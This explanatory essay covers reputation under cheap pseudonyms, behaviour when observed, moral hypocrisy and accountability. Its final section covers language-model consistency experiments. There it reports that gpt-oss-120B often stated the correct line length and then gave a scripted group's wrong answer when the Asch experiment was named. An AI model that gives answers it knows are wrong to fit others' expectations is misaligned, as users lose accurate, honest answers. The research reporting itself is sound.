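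An established member who cheats gains 1 and takes a new name. He is still on the site in the next round with probability 1 − *α*. He then meets an established member with probability 1 − *α* and loses 2*q* on average, because being cheated turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. With probability *α* he meets another newcomer. Under his old name he could have cheated her with probability *q* and gained 2 instead of 1, so he loses *q*. His expected loss is

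(1 − *α*)[2*q*(1 − *α*) + *qα*] = (1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q*.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least 1, so established members must cheat newcomers with a probability of at least

1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)).

When *α* is 0.1, that is 58 percent. Each time someone cheats, the pair gains 1 in total instead of 2. In any round, a share *α*(1 − *α*) of members are established and facing a newcomer, so the average payoff per member is

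1 − *α*(1 − *α*)*q* = 1 − *α* / (2 − *α*),

or about 0.95.

| Members leaving each round | How often newcomers are cheated by established members | Newcomer's average in the first round | Established member's average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 58% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 69% | −0.11 | 1.14 | 0.89 |

The average loss per member is small, but newcomers bear nearly all of it in their first round. With *α* at 0.1, a newcomer earns about 1.05 less in that round than under full honesty. Over an average stay of ten rounds, members recover about half of this loss by cheating later newcomers, but those who leave early recover little or nothing.

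In practice, newcomers usually face milder disadvantages. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, and people who trade cards for the game Magic expect the person without a reputation to send first. New eBay sellers also get lower prices, as Resnick and colleagues found when they sold postcards.

### Why mistakes rule out a kinder rule

If nobody ever made mistakes, newcomers would not have to pay. Members could trust everyone until somebody cheated, after which everyone would cheat forever. This threat would deter cheating, but in practice a single typing error or malicious member would end honest trade for good.

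Punishing for only a few rounds doesn't solve the problem in a large group. If 1,000 members each make a mistake 1 percent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no mistakes, so the group would be punishing almost constantly. Treating newcomers badly only after rounds with an unusual amount of cheating would do little to deter cheats, because one person's cheating barely changes the total. A cheat who returned under a new name could expect much the same treatment as if he had been honest.

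Established members must therefore do better than newcomers on average, enough to make a fresh start unattractive. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established members to cheat newcomers, because part of what a newcomer loses goes to the person who cheats them. Having newcomers start with small trades would be less efficient, since nobody gains what they give up. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better than this one, known as "paying dues," if the group is large, mistakes are rare but do not disappear, and fewer than 30 percent of members leave each round. Honest newcomers have to accept this loss too because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

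### Shedding a bad name over and over

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang study *whitewashers*, who cheat by never helping anyone and change their name after every encounter, so they always look like strangers. The model uses the rules of indirect reciprocity, and successful strategies spread. Some other people check records, help anyone known to have helped others, and help strangers with probability *p*.

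In the cement mixer example, the lender loses 1 and the borrower gains 4. Suppose nine in ten builders check records, and they know one another's records nine times in ten. With an average of ten rounds, checkers do better than whitewashers only if they help fewer than about 27 percent of strangers. With an average of 100 rounds, the limit falls to about 9 percent. More rounds usually help to deter cheats, because an ordinary cheat gets less help as his bad reputation spreads. But they help whitewashers, whose reputations never get worse.

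Wariness still lowers payoffs after the whitewashers have gone. The average payoff per round is then *p*(*b* − *c*)/2, where *b* is the benefit of help and *c* its cost. When *p* is 27 percent, that is about 0.4, compared with 1.5 if everyone always helped. Part of the loss probably comes from the model's use of image scoring, under which a builder who turns away a stranger gets a bad name himself. The exact limits also depend on the records people start with. If everyone starts with a good name, checkers can sometimes win even if they help more than half of strangers. If everyone starts with a bad name, whitewashers always win.

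### What people do when they can hide

In *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, Kamei (2015) tested how people behave when they can conceal who they are. The 236 participants played in groups of four, with random partners in each round. If both partners cooperated, they got 25 points each, and if both cheated, they got 10 each. If only one cheated, the cheater got 30 and the other got 5. Some participants could hide their identification number, either for free or for 2 points. The table shows how often people cooperated.

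| | Only partners see a player's conduct | The whole group sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Number always shown | 62% | 76% |
| Hiding is free | 30% | 57% |
| Hiding costs 2 points | 67% | 73% |

When hiding was free, participants hid in 30 to 40 percent of rounds, and those who hid seldom cooperated. When hiding cost 2 points, they hid in about 3 percent. The fee was smaller than the 5 points a player could gain by cheating a cooperative partner, so the fee alone did not remove the temptation. Partners also distrusted anyone who hid, and this distrust and the fee together seem to have been enough to deter most hiding. Kamei ran only two sessions for each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

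Partners in this experiment knew when someone had concealed their number, so hiding was also easier to spot than a new account would be. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, studied a market where returning cheats looked like real newcomers. Buyers chose how much money to entrust to sellers, the experimenter tripled it, and sellers decided how much to send back before buyers rated them. New sellers joined during the 20 rounds, and in one version of the market sellers could erase their ratings and start again.

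When sellers could change their names, buyers trusted them less, especially new ones, and sellers returned less. Some sellers kept their names and dealt fairly, while others cheated and changed names repeatedly. The cheats earned more than the fair sellers, which did not happen when ratings were permanent. In Friedman and Resnick's model, distrust of newcomers is just strong enough to prevent this. Wibral's buyers distrusted newcomers too little to prevent it, but they still made money on average by trusting sellers.

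Good names also seem to be worth more where people can drop bad ones. Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003), in *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, compared laboratory markets with permanent and changeable names. With permanent names, reputations made the whole market work better but brought individual traders little extra profit. With changeable names, traders who had built up good reputations earned substantially more than others. But they report in *The role of reputation in open and closed societies* that reputations did much less to keep poor goods from taking over the market when names could be changed.

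The sociologist Peter Kollock argued that reputation can still work when names are easy to change, because traders with a record of good deals keep their names to avoid losing that record. Traders with a record of complaints gain by changing theirs, so systems that let people accumulate praise should work better than systems that only collect complaints.

Before the internet, traders often relied on closed groups. In the eleventh century, Maghribi merchants shared information about dishonest agents across the Mediterranean, and an agent they expelled could no longer work for any of them. In Japan, the government in Edo banned merchants' guilds several times over two and a half centuries, and each time trade fell so sharply that the government had to bring them back.

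### Fees, deposits and one pseudonym per person

A website can charge for new names instead of relying on members to mistreat newcomers. In the swap example, a cheat gains 1 now and pays for a new name only if he stays, so the fee must be at least 1 / (1 − *α*), or about 1.11, to deter cheating. A fee wastes less than a tedious registration process because somebody receives the money.

But the same fee burdens some people more than others. Suppose a wealthy member feels the loss of a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. A fee that deters him from cheating must then be about 111 when *α* = 0.1. A poor member can expect to gain only about 10 from all her trades, so she will not join. Friedman and Resnick add that the best fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the richest cheats. The site could pay the fees back to its members over time, but people who plan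 to leave soon would not recover their money, and others might stay just to collect it.

A deposit is fairer to honest members, who can get it back. It works like a commitment contract in which members lose the money if they misbehave. However, some authority has to decide who has misbehaved, and a poor newcomer still has to find the money.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an issuer checks each person's identity and gives them only one certified pseudonym for a particular site or group of sites. Members can still use other names, but they have a reason to use the certified one because others will cheat anyone without a certificate. Newcomers with a certificate no longer have to accept being cheated at first. Rich and poor members have the same reason to behave, because neither can buy a second certificate.

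The issuer can use a *blind signature* to do this without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare it to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The member writes her pseudonym on a letter and seals it in the envelope. The issuer checks her real signature on the outside and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. The member then opens the envelope and has a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen.

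Arithmetic can do the same job. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. If the signature is valid, the remainder is the original number. A member whose pseudonym is 5 picks a secret number, say 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The issuer signs the 7 and returns 28. She divides 28 by her secret 2 to get 14, a valid signature on 5, since 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

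The protection has gaps. An issuer who sees a new pseudonym appear just after a certificate request can guess whose it is, so members should wait before using their new pseudonyms. Someone can also collect several certificates by borrowing other people's identities. A site can have only one issuer unless rival issuers share lists of whom they have already served.

### Selling a good name, or cashing it in

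Owners can also sell a good name. A builder about to retire has little reason to do careful work unless a buyer will pay for his firm's reputation. In the model from Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

Customers may be misled if they don't know that a firm has changed hands. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, shows that in such a case an active market for names arises, and that good firms can never be the only ones buying good names. If they were, customers would trust any firm with such a name, and bad firms would want one too. Filipovich (2000) doubts that this trade helps. In several models, letting people sell their names did not improve the quality of what they sold, and sometimes made it worse.

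A seller can also cash in his name by taking payment for orders and disappearing. This *exit scam* is a common danger on illegal online drug markets, where buyers cannot go to court and usually don't know who the seller is. Suppose a seller's good name brings him $100 more profit a week than a new name would, and his weekly discount factor is 0.98. His name is worth

100 × 0.98 / 0.02 = $4,900.

A seller on an online drug market gains by vanishing when filling the orders he has already been paid for would cost him more than his name is worth. If he fears arrest and his discount factor falls to 0.9, his name is worth only $900. Many of these markets therefore hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, but the operators can vanish too. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest, shut it down and kept the bitcoins it was holding for customers.

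### What anonymity is worth

If websites required real names, a bad reputation would be harder to shed, but some people would lose a great deal. Friedman and Resnick point out that support groups for people with AIDS could not function if members feared that their employers or neighbors would find out. Whistleblowers and political dissidents also need to keep what they say separate from the rest of their lives, and many other people want to keep their purchases private.

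South Korea tried to curb online abuse with a real-name rule. Large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted, usually through a national registration number, and keep the information for months. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. It found no convincing evidence that malicious posts had fallen substantially, while the rule gave users a reason to move to foreign sites. The court accepted that the government could act against abuse but noted that the authorities could already delete posts, trace their authors and prosecute them. It also considered anonymous speech constitutionally important and the stored identity data a risk to users.

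Research on news comments suggests that people may behave better under a lasting name even if it isn't their real one. In 2014 Arthur Santana found more incivility where commenters were anonymous, and Kevin Coe and his colleagues found that frequent commenters were more civil than occasional ones. Both studies compared different people, so they do not prove that a lasting name makes anyone more civil. But an abusive user with an established account has more to lose from a ban if a new account is worth less to him or takes money or effort to get. Some recent proposals for online forums therefore revive the idea of one certified pseudonym per person, with a record that the holder cannot sell. This would also make it harder for one person to pose as many people by running AI agents.

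The designers of such a system still have to decide how much of a person's activity one pseudonym should cover. It could apply to eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies, to all of eBay, or to every auction site. A wider scope gives observers a longer record and gives a cheat fewer places to start again. It also lets observers compare a person's conduct across situations, which many people use pseudonyms to prevent. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous group who doesn't want his comments there linked to what he writes elsewhere.

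## How much human consistency depends on being observed

If people behave consistently because others are watching, they should behave differently when unobserved. Experimenters test this by comparing participants who act in front of others with participants who act in private. Most of these experiments measure *prosocial* behavior, meaning acts that benefit other people, such as giving money or donating blood.

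### How much difference an observer makes

Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. People behaved more prosocially on average when others could observe them, but the correlation was only 0.14. With a correlation that small, knowing whether someone was observed would let you predict whether they behaved prosocially about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

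The effect was larger in some settings than in others:

| Setting | Correlation | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching, only a hint of it | 0.10 | 49 |
| Other participants watching | 0.15 | 45 |
| Experimenter watching | 0.20 | 12 |
| Bystander watching | 0.35 | 12 |
| One decision | 0.11 | 94 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.27 | 25 |
| Decision cannot affect how others respond | 0.12 | 110 |
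| Decision can affect how others respond | 0.25 | 24 |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.08 | 35 |
| In the laboratory | 0.17 | 99 |

Theories of reputation predict that observation should matter most when decisions repeat and when others can respond to them. Observation did matter more in both cases, but when Bradley and colleagues analyzed the significant factors together, only repetition still made a difference. Bystanders had a larger effect than other participants, which fits the theories less well because other participants are better placed to reward or punish a player. Close scrutiny may explain this, since in one experiment the bystanders stood directly behind the players.

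The results also vary far more than chance would produce. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, being observed would make people less generous in about one setting in five. Bradley and colleagues cite field experiments on charitable giving in Morocco as a case where this happened. Other studies, such as *Green when seen?*, a laboratory study of environmental conservation, found no effect, although the Iowa households that expected to see their names published did save energy.

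### Pictures of eyes

In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that players in a game gave more money when they saw shapes resembling eyes. Because the players knew they were anonymous and the shapes were not realistic, the finding suggested that people detect and respond to another's gaze automatically (Nettle, 2013). If so, promising participants anonymity would not show experimenters how people behave unobserved, because participants might still act as if someone were watching.

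*Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) combined the later experiments in two meta-analyses and found no evidence that images of eyes make people more generous. One of the two covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. Bradley and colleagues' figure of 0.10 for mere hints of being watched doesn't contradict this, because it includes other kinds of hint and some studies that Northover's team left out.

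Eye images may still discourage bad behavior. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that the images reduced antisocial behavior by 35 percent. They note that reviews of security cameras have found a reduction in crime of only 16 percent. The 35 percent is probably too high, because the experiments averaged only about 136 participants each and it would be surprising if a picture that records nothing worked twice as well as a camera. The comparison with cameras is imperfect, however, since the two figures cover different offenses in different places.

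Eye images might also work without making anyone feel watched, because participants may infer from them what the experimenter expects. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers*. They tested the images in the field and found no effect.

Daniel Nettle, whose group had tested images of watching eyes on people paying for coffee, accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), he argues that the meta-analysis on generosity left out the conditions in which the images might work, and that more laboratory replications will not settle whether they do. He may be right about some real-world settings, but in the experiments on anonymous giving and honesty, the evidence suggests that a promise of anonymity removes most of the effect of being watched.

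### Giving under a number, a cartoon or a photograph

In *Doing Good in the Digital World*, Guo (2023) tested how much of a person others need to see. He put 308 people into groups of four to play 32 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which was doubled and shared equally among the four. If everyone gave all their points, each ended the round with 40, but a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended with 50.

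In the anonymous version, players learned only the total in the fund, and they gave 47 percent of their points on average. In the other versions, each player was identified by a random number, a cartoon face they had designed, or a photograph. Players saw the four contributions either in a separate list or matched to the players who made them.

| Players appeared as | Contributions in a separate list | Contributions next to each player |
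|---|---|---|
| Number | 69% | 77% |
| Cartoon | 54% | 79% |
| Photograph | 70% | 79% |

Players gave about as much when identified by a random number as when identified by their face. They seem to have cared about their record within the group, even though the number meant nothing elsewhere, and were probably not afraid of being recognized on campus afterward.

Some of the increase had little to do with reputation. Players who saw individual contributions gave more after rounds in which others had given more than they had, and less after someone had given nothing. They adjusted to what the list showed was normal in their group. In a similar 2004 experiment, James Andreoni and Ragan Petrie found that photographs and a list of contributions raised giving when shown together, but not when either was shown alone.

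The anonymous players gave 47 percent, three-fifths of what the most visible players gave, in a game where a selfish player would give nothing. Some of this generosity might have disappeared with time, since contributions fell over the 32 rounds in every version of the game.

### A coin that nobody else sees

*In a Very Different Voice* (1997) describes experiments in which Daniel Batson and his colleagues gave people the chance to look fair while acting unfairly in private. Each participant had to divide a pleasant task and a dull one between herself and another student. When the experimenters did not mention fairness, 16 of 20 took the pleasant task, although only one of them said afterward that this was the moral choice. In the next study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants did so in private, and nine of those ten gave themselves the pleasant task. If all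 ten had followed a fair coin, at least nine would have won the pleasant task only about 1% of the time.

Batson's participants adopted a fair procedure and then departed from it. He called this *moral hypocrisy*, a wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. It differs from preaching against one's own conduct, because the participants did not condemn anybody.

The groups were tiny, but Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, repeated the design online with 1,151 people, who divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and a stranger. In the largest of their three studies, 242 of 607 people said they would flip a coin, and 69 percent of those reported getting the short task. If they all flipped, about half lost, and about 39 percent of the losers lied. The other 61 percent accepted an extra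 15 minutes of arithmetic for the same pay, although nobody could have caught them lying.

Dong and colleagues' other result is harder to explain. In one study, people could choose to use a computerized randomizer, which always assigned them the long task. Of those who used it, 88 percent did the short task anyway, even though the researchers could see who had cheated. Being observed evidently does not guarantee honesty. They suggest that some participants may not have believed that the draw was random.

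In the largest study, 51 percent of people who were told they were morally superior to most others either flipped the coin or took the long task outright, compared with 43 percent of those told they were average. Being told this did not change how honestly people reported the result of the flip.

*Moral hypocrisy* (2014), a set of three studies with 256 people, found that participants would let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. People who valued conformity were more likely to be hypocrites, and people who cared about everyone's welfare were more likely to act with integrity. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson concluded that he and his colleagues had found little evidence that people act morally in order to be moral. That conclusion is too bleak to fit Dong's results, in which most of the losers seem to have told the truth.

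### Children and chimpanzees

Five-year-olds already behave differently when someone is watching. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (2012), Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello gave 96 children a sheet to fill with stickers. In one task, the child was one sticker short and could steal it from a sheet meant for another child. In the other, the child had a spare sticker and could give it away or keep it. Some children were alone, while others had a slightly older child sitting nearby who had been asked to watch.

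The researchers ran a similar test with 14 chimpanzees, who could pull a rope to move food toward or away from another chimpanzee. A high-ranking male sometimes watched.

| | Watched | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Children stole | 4% | 24% |
| Children helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees "stole" | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees helped | 34% | 36% |

The difference in children's stealing is statistically reliable, but the difference in helping is only a trend. The chimpanzee result is weaker evidence, because pulling the rope in the stealing task only put the food out of everyone's reach. A chimpanzee gained nothing by stealing, so it had little reason to restrain itself in front of the male. Engelmann and colleagues mention that some other animals do respond to an audience, such as cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish and cooperate more when others are watching.

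Children also learn early that they can protect a reputation by lying. According to *Being honest won't pay*, five-year-olds who had kept most of their stickers later told other children they had shared more than they had. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* describes two earlier experiments with a guessing game. Children who heard that others thought them good cheated less, even when nobody was watching, but those who heard that others thought them smart cheated more, presumably because it helped them look smart.

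The chimpanzees seemed not to care about their reputations and behaved almost identically in public and in private. The children's concern for reputation made them behave better when observed, and so less consistently across situations.

### Having to explain oneself

Observers may also ask people to explain themselves, and psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgment to others *accountability*. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. They found that the effect depends largely on what people know about the audience and whether they have already made up their minds.

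A surveyor inspecting a homeowner's floor joists may know beforehand that she will ask how he reached his verdict, but not what she hopes to hear. He is then likely to look harder and to consider how he might be wrong. If she tells him that she is desperate to sell the house, he will be tempted to find the joists sound. If he learns only after giving his verdict that he must defend it, he will probably look for reasons why he was right. Psychologists call this last response *defensive bolstering*. It makes the surveyor more consistent over time, but he may stick to a wrong verdict and leave the homeowner with rotten joists.

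People with several audiences may pay most attention to whichever can hurt them most. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which accountability did not always lead advertising agency staff to emphasize the most accurate information, and could lead them to favor information that the people they answered to would accept. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

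Audiences can reduce the damage by asking for reasons early and keeping their own opinions to themselves. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that support judging people by how they reach decisions rather than by results alone, but also points out gaps in that research.

### Do other people make us coherent?

The discussion so far has covered how observers influence people whose habits and values are already settled. Three philosophers argue that observers helped settle those habits and values in the first place.

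People have many competing impulses and don't naturally have the stable preferences that economic theory assumes. In *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), Don Ross argues that they become more like the agents in the theory because they have to coordinate with others repeatedly. A person presents herself as a certain kind of person, and others come to rely on it. If she then acts differently, they become less willing to cooperate with her.

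Victoria McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that everyday talk about beliefs and intentions shapes behavior as well as describing minds. A man who says he intends to repay a loan gives others the right to expect it and to ask for an explanation if he doesn't. On her account, children who learn to talk this way also learn to act so that the talk is true of them. People can then predict one another, much as chess players can because they have learned the same game.

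Tadeusz Zawidzki uses the term *mindshaping* for the ways imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make people similar. In his 2013 book of that name, he argues that people understand one another so well largely because of this similarity.

Suppose the homeowner's friends know her as careful with money. When she comes home with an expensive car, they tease her and ask what happened. After a few years of this, she asks herself the same question in the showroom, even if nobody is watching.

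She has internalized their standard, so her thrift in private is not evidence against the importance of observers. The experiments above remove observers for a few minutes, which can show whether being watched deters people but not where their standards came from. The 61 percent of losers who accepted the long task and the children who left the sticker alone in 76 percent of unwatched trials might have learned honesty from other people's demands, or might have been inclined to it anyway. A thesis that fits both possibilities needs other evidence to support it.

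A well-known explanation of why people are honest in private has lost support. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In their experiment, people who recalled the Ten Commandments cheated by 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who recalled books they had read. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined repetitions of the experiment by many research teams. In its main analysis of 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than the others. People may still limit their cheating to protect their self-image, but a moral reminder doesn't seem to strengthen that motive.

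Habit produces some consistency without any demand for coherence. The employees who staked money on going to the gym were still exercising more several years later, when the contract no longer bound them. A woman who locks her door every night does it because she is going to bed, and she may never have described herself as careful. But habits depend on particular cues, so they mainly produce consistency within one type of situation and do little to make someone who is honest with clients honest with the tax office.

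Values might keep people consistent when no one is watching, as the link between concern for others' welfare and integrity suggests, but people's reports of their values are an unreliable guide. In both of Dong's studies with a private coin flip, people who said that being moral was important to them reported the result no more honestly than others did.

The thesis is plausible as an account of how people acquire standards, and children's early concern with reputation fits it. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* suggests that this concern may lead children to notice what others want and then conform. A proper test would compare people who were held closely to their word while growing up with people who were not, and these experiments do not make that comparison. Even if the thesis is true, adults would not necessarily become incoherent without observers.

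### Two ways to satisfy observers without becoming consistent

Observers can demand consistency only in the conduct they see. A builder might boast to his friends that he overcharged a client, and tell his clients that he never overcharges. Each group will think him consistent unless it learns what he told the other. The children who kept their stickers and then claimed to have shared them did much the same with two audiences, themselves and their peers. A person who gives each audience what it wants can therefore be less consistent across situations than someone who ignores them all.

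People can also satisfy a demand for consistency by changing their standards to fit their past behavior. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson's team repeated the coin experiment with a clearly labeled coin, so that nobody could misread the result in their own favor. Participants still didn't assign the tasks fairly. They did so only when the experimenters made them self-aware, which led them to compare their conduct with their standards.

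Self-awareness led more participants to act morally only if they had moral standards in mind before they acted. Otherwise, fewer of them acted morally, and they changed their standards to match their behavior, which also removed the conflict between the two but did not make them fairer.

Flipping a coin can give people an excuse for taking the better task. Participants who flipped a coin and then took that task rated their conduct as more moral than those who took it without flipping. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether the higher ratings came from people who had honestly won the toss, and found no support for that explanation. Similarly, a builder asked to explain a high bill may give a good explanation without lowering the bill, and may come to believe the explanation.

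### What these experiments leave unmeasured

Most of the experiments measure how generous or honest a group is, and a group can become more generous while its members become less consistent. Suppose that without observers half of the people in a town always give to charity when asked and half never do. Each person acts the same way on any two occasions. Now suppose that observation leads everyone to give 80 percent of the time, at random. Giving has risen from 50 to 80 percent, but the chance that a person acts the same way twice has fallen from 100 percent to

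0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The averages would show only the improvement. Many of the experiments also compare different people and measure each person's conduct only once, so they cannot detect the loss.

Guo's data come closer to measuring consistency, because he followed the same players for 32 rounds. For each extra point that players gave in one round, they gave about 0.48 points more in the next if they were anonymous, and 0.80 if everyone could see their contributions. These estimates allow for what the rest of the group had done, and they suggest that observed players were steadier over time. But in a simpler version of the estimate, the figures were 0.45 and 0.60, a gap that could be due to chance. Many visible players were also giving everything they had, which left them little room to vary.

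There is even less research on whether people do what they say. Batson's design covers a small part of this question, because choosing to flip the coin implies a promise to respect the result, but few of the other experiments ask people for a position and then check whether they stick to it in private.

A direct test would follow the same people through several kinds of situation, sometimes observed and sometimes not, and measure how consistently each person behaves. Mischel and Shoda followed the same children across situations at a summer camp, but observers watched and recorded the children throughout, so the results cannot show how stable their behavior would have been without an audience.

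## Whether language models keep to what they have said

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people keep promises, defend opinions and make excuses. It has no neighbors or customers who would penalize it for contradicting itself. If models still tend to stick to what they have said, the consistency effect can arise without anyone enforcing it.

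### What a model carries forward

Suppose the homeowner asks a chatbot on Monday whether $10,000 is a fair price for her kitchen, and it says yes. When she asks a follow-up question, the software feeds the whole conversation, including the first answer, back into the model, which computes its reply from that text. The text a model can take into account at one time is its *context window*. If she opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the context window no longer contains Monday's text, so the model has no record of having said yes.

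Some chatbots have a memory feature that saves notes from one conversation and adds them to later ones, so Tuesday's text might include a line about her quote. Otherwise only the model's *weights* carry over, the billions of numbers its developer set during training. They contain no record of Monday's conversation, but they make a similar answer likely on Tuesday, just as a builder who has lost his notes will probably quote a similar price for the same kitchen.

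Models differ in how consistently they answer the same question. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most likely answer about 98 percent of the time, so its answers in two fresh conversations would nearly always match. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its most likely answer about 69 percent of the time, so its answers would match only about half the time.

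Wang and Koch also reworded some of the dilemmas. The models' most likely answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50 to 75 percent of dilemmas, but their ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.87). Like Funder's talkative people, the models showed more relative than absolute consistency.

### An essay about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the essay experiment on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The team included Eddie Harmon-Jones, who had defended the original experiment after the 39-laboratory replication found that free choice made no difference.

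In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution in statistics. It wrote each essay in a separate conversation, with ChatGPT's memory switched off. The researchers told the model that it could choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. They then introduced what they described as an unrelated task and asked the model four questions about Putin, to be answered on a seven-point scale with its true perceptions based on its broad knowledge. After both the favorable and the unfavorable essays, GPT-4o's ratings moved about one standard deviation in the direction of the essay.

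The second study, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice mattered. Half of the prompts offered a choice as before, and the other half required an essay. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations, where 0 is the average of all conversations.

| Essay | Model ordered to write it | Model offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
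| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice widened the gap by about a third. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose and then found them more persuasive, Lehr and colleagues had another model rate all 600 essays about Putin. The effect of choice remained after they controlled for the ratings. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self, but they did not claim that it is conscious, and they thought the effect was most likely a kind of mimicry.

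They also describe the effects as far larger than those in people, but this is partly due to how they measured them. A standardized effect divides the shift by the spread of the answers, and answers from 150 conversations with one model vary less than answers from 150 people. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives one shift in scale points, with GPT-4o rating Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one. That is about three-quarters of a point each way, or an eighth of the scale. The students in the human replication moved about half a point on a nine-point scale, or a fifteenth. As a share of the scale, GPT-4o moved about twice as far.

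### Did it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, but had GPT-4o write the essay in some conversations and supplied it in the user's message in others. The ratings shifted toward the essay in both cases, and also when the researchers put the entire exchange into a single message with labels showing who had written what.

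Neither dissonance theory nor self-perception theory predicts that a homeowner would feel bound by someone else's letter accepting a quote. If GPT-4o's ratings shift regardless of who wrote the essay, the model's own authorship isn't needed to explain the basic shift, because any text in the context window influences what it writes next.

Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so they did not retest its effect, which was the more surprising result. They object that small changes in a prompt's wording or format often have odd effects on a model's output, and that nothing distinguishes the effect of choice from these. The prompts that offered a choice did use different words from those that gave an order. The Harvard Gazette mentions replications with essays on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so the result is probably not peculiar to Putin. Researchers would need to test many differently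 worded offers and orders to separate the effect of choice from the effect of wording.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as human, since they had claimed only that it mimics dissonance. They also say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

Whoever is right, it is odd that GPT-4o was sensitive to an offer of free choice when thousands of students were not. Lehr told the Gazette that nobody had expected dissonance to be embedded in language as prejudice is. But textbooks and journals have described this experiment for decades, nearly always concluding that choice matters, and a model trained on them could reproduce the published result even if people don't. No one has tested this explanation for the essays, though a similar test exists for other classic experiments.

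### Acting out a famous experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reran several psychology experiments on language models whose weights anyone can download. In each experiment, some prompts named the original study and others presented the same task as routine. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of participants go along with them. Bose replaced the other people with scripted answers.

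OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went along with the group in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment, and never when it didn't. It often stated the correct answer before giving the group's. When invented symbols replaced the lines, with the experiment still named, the rate fell to 39 percent. Two of Meta's Llama models hardly ever conformed with either kind of prompt. Bose cautions that gpt-oss-120B may not have been recalling the experiment, because its name is itself close to an instruction to conform.

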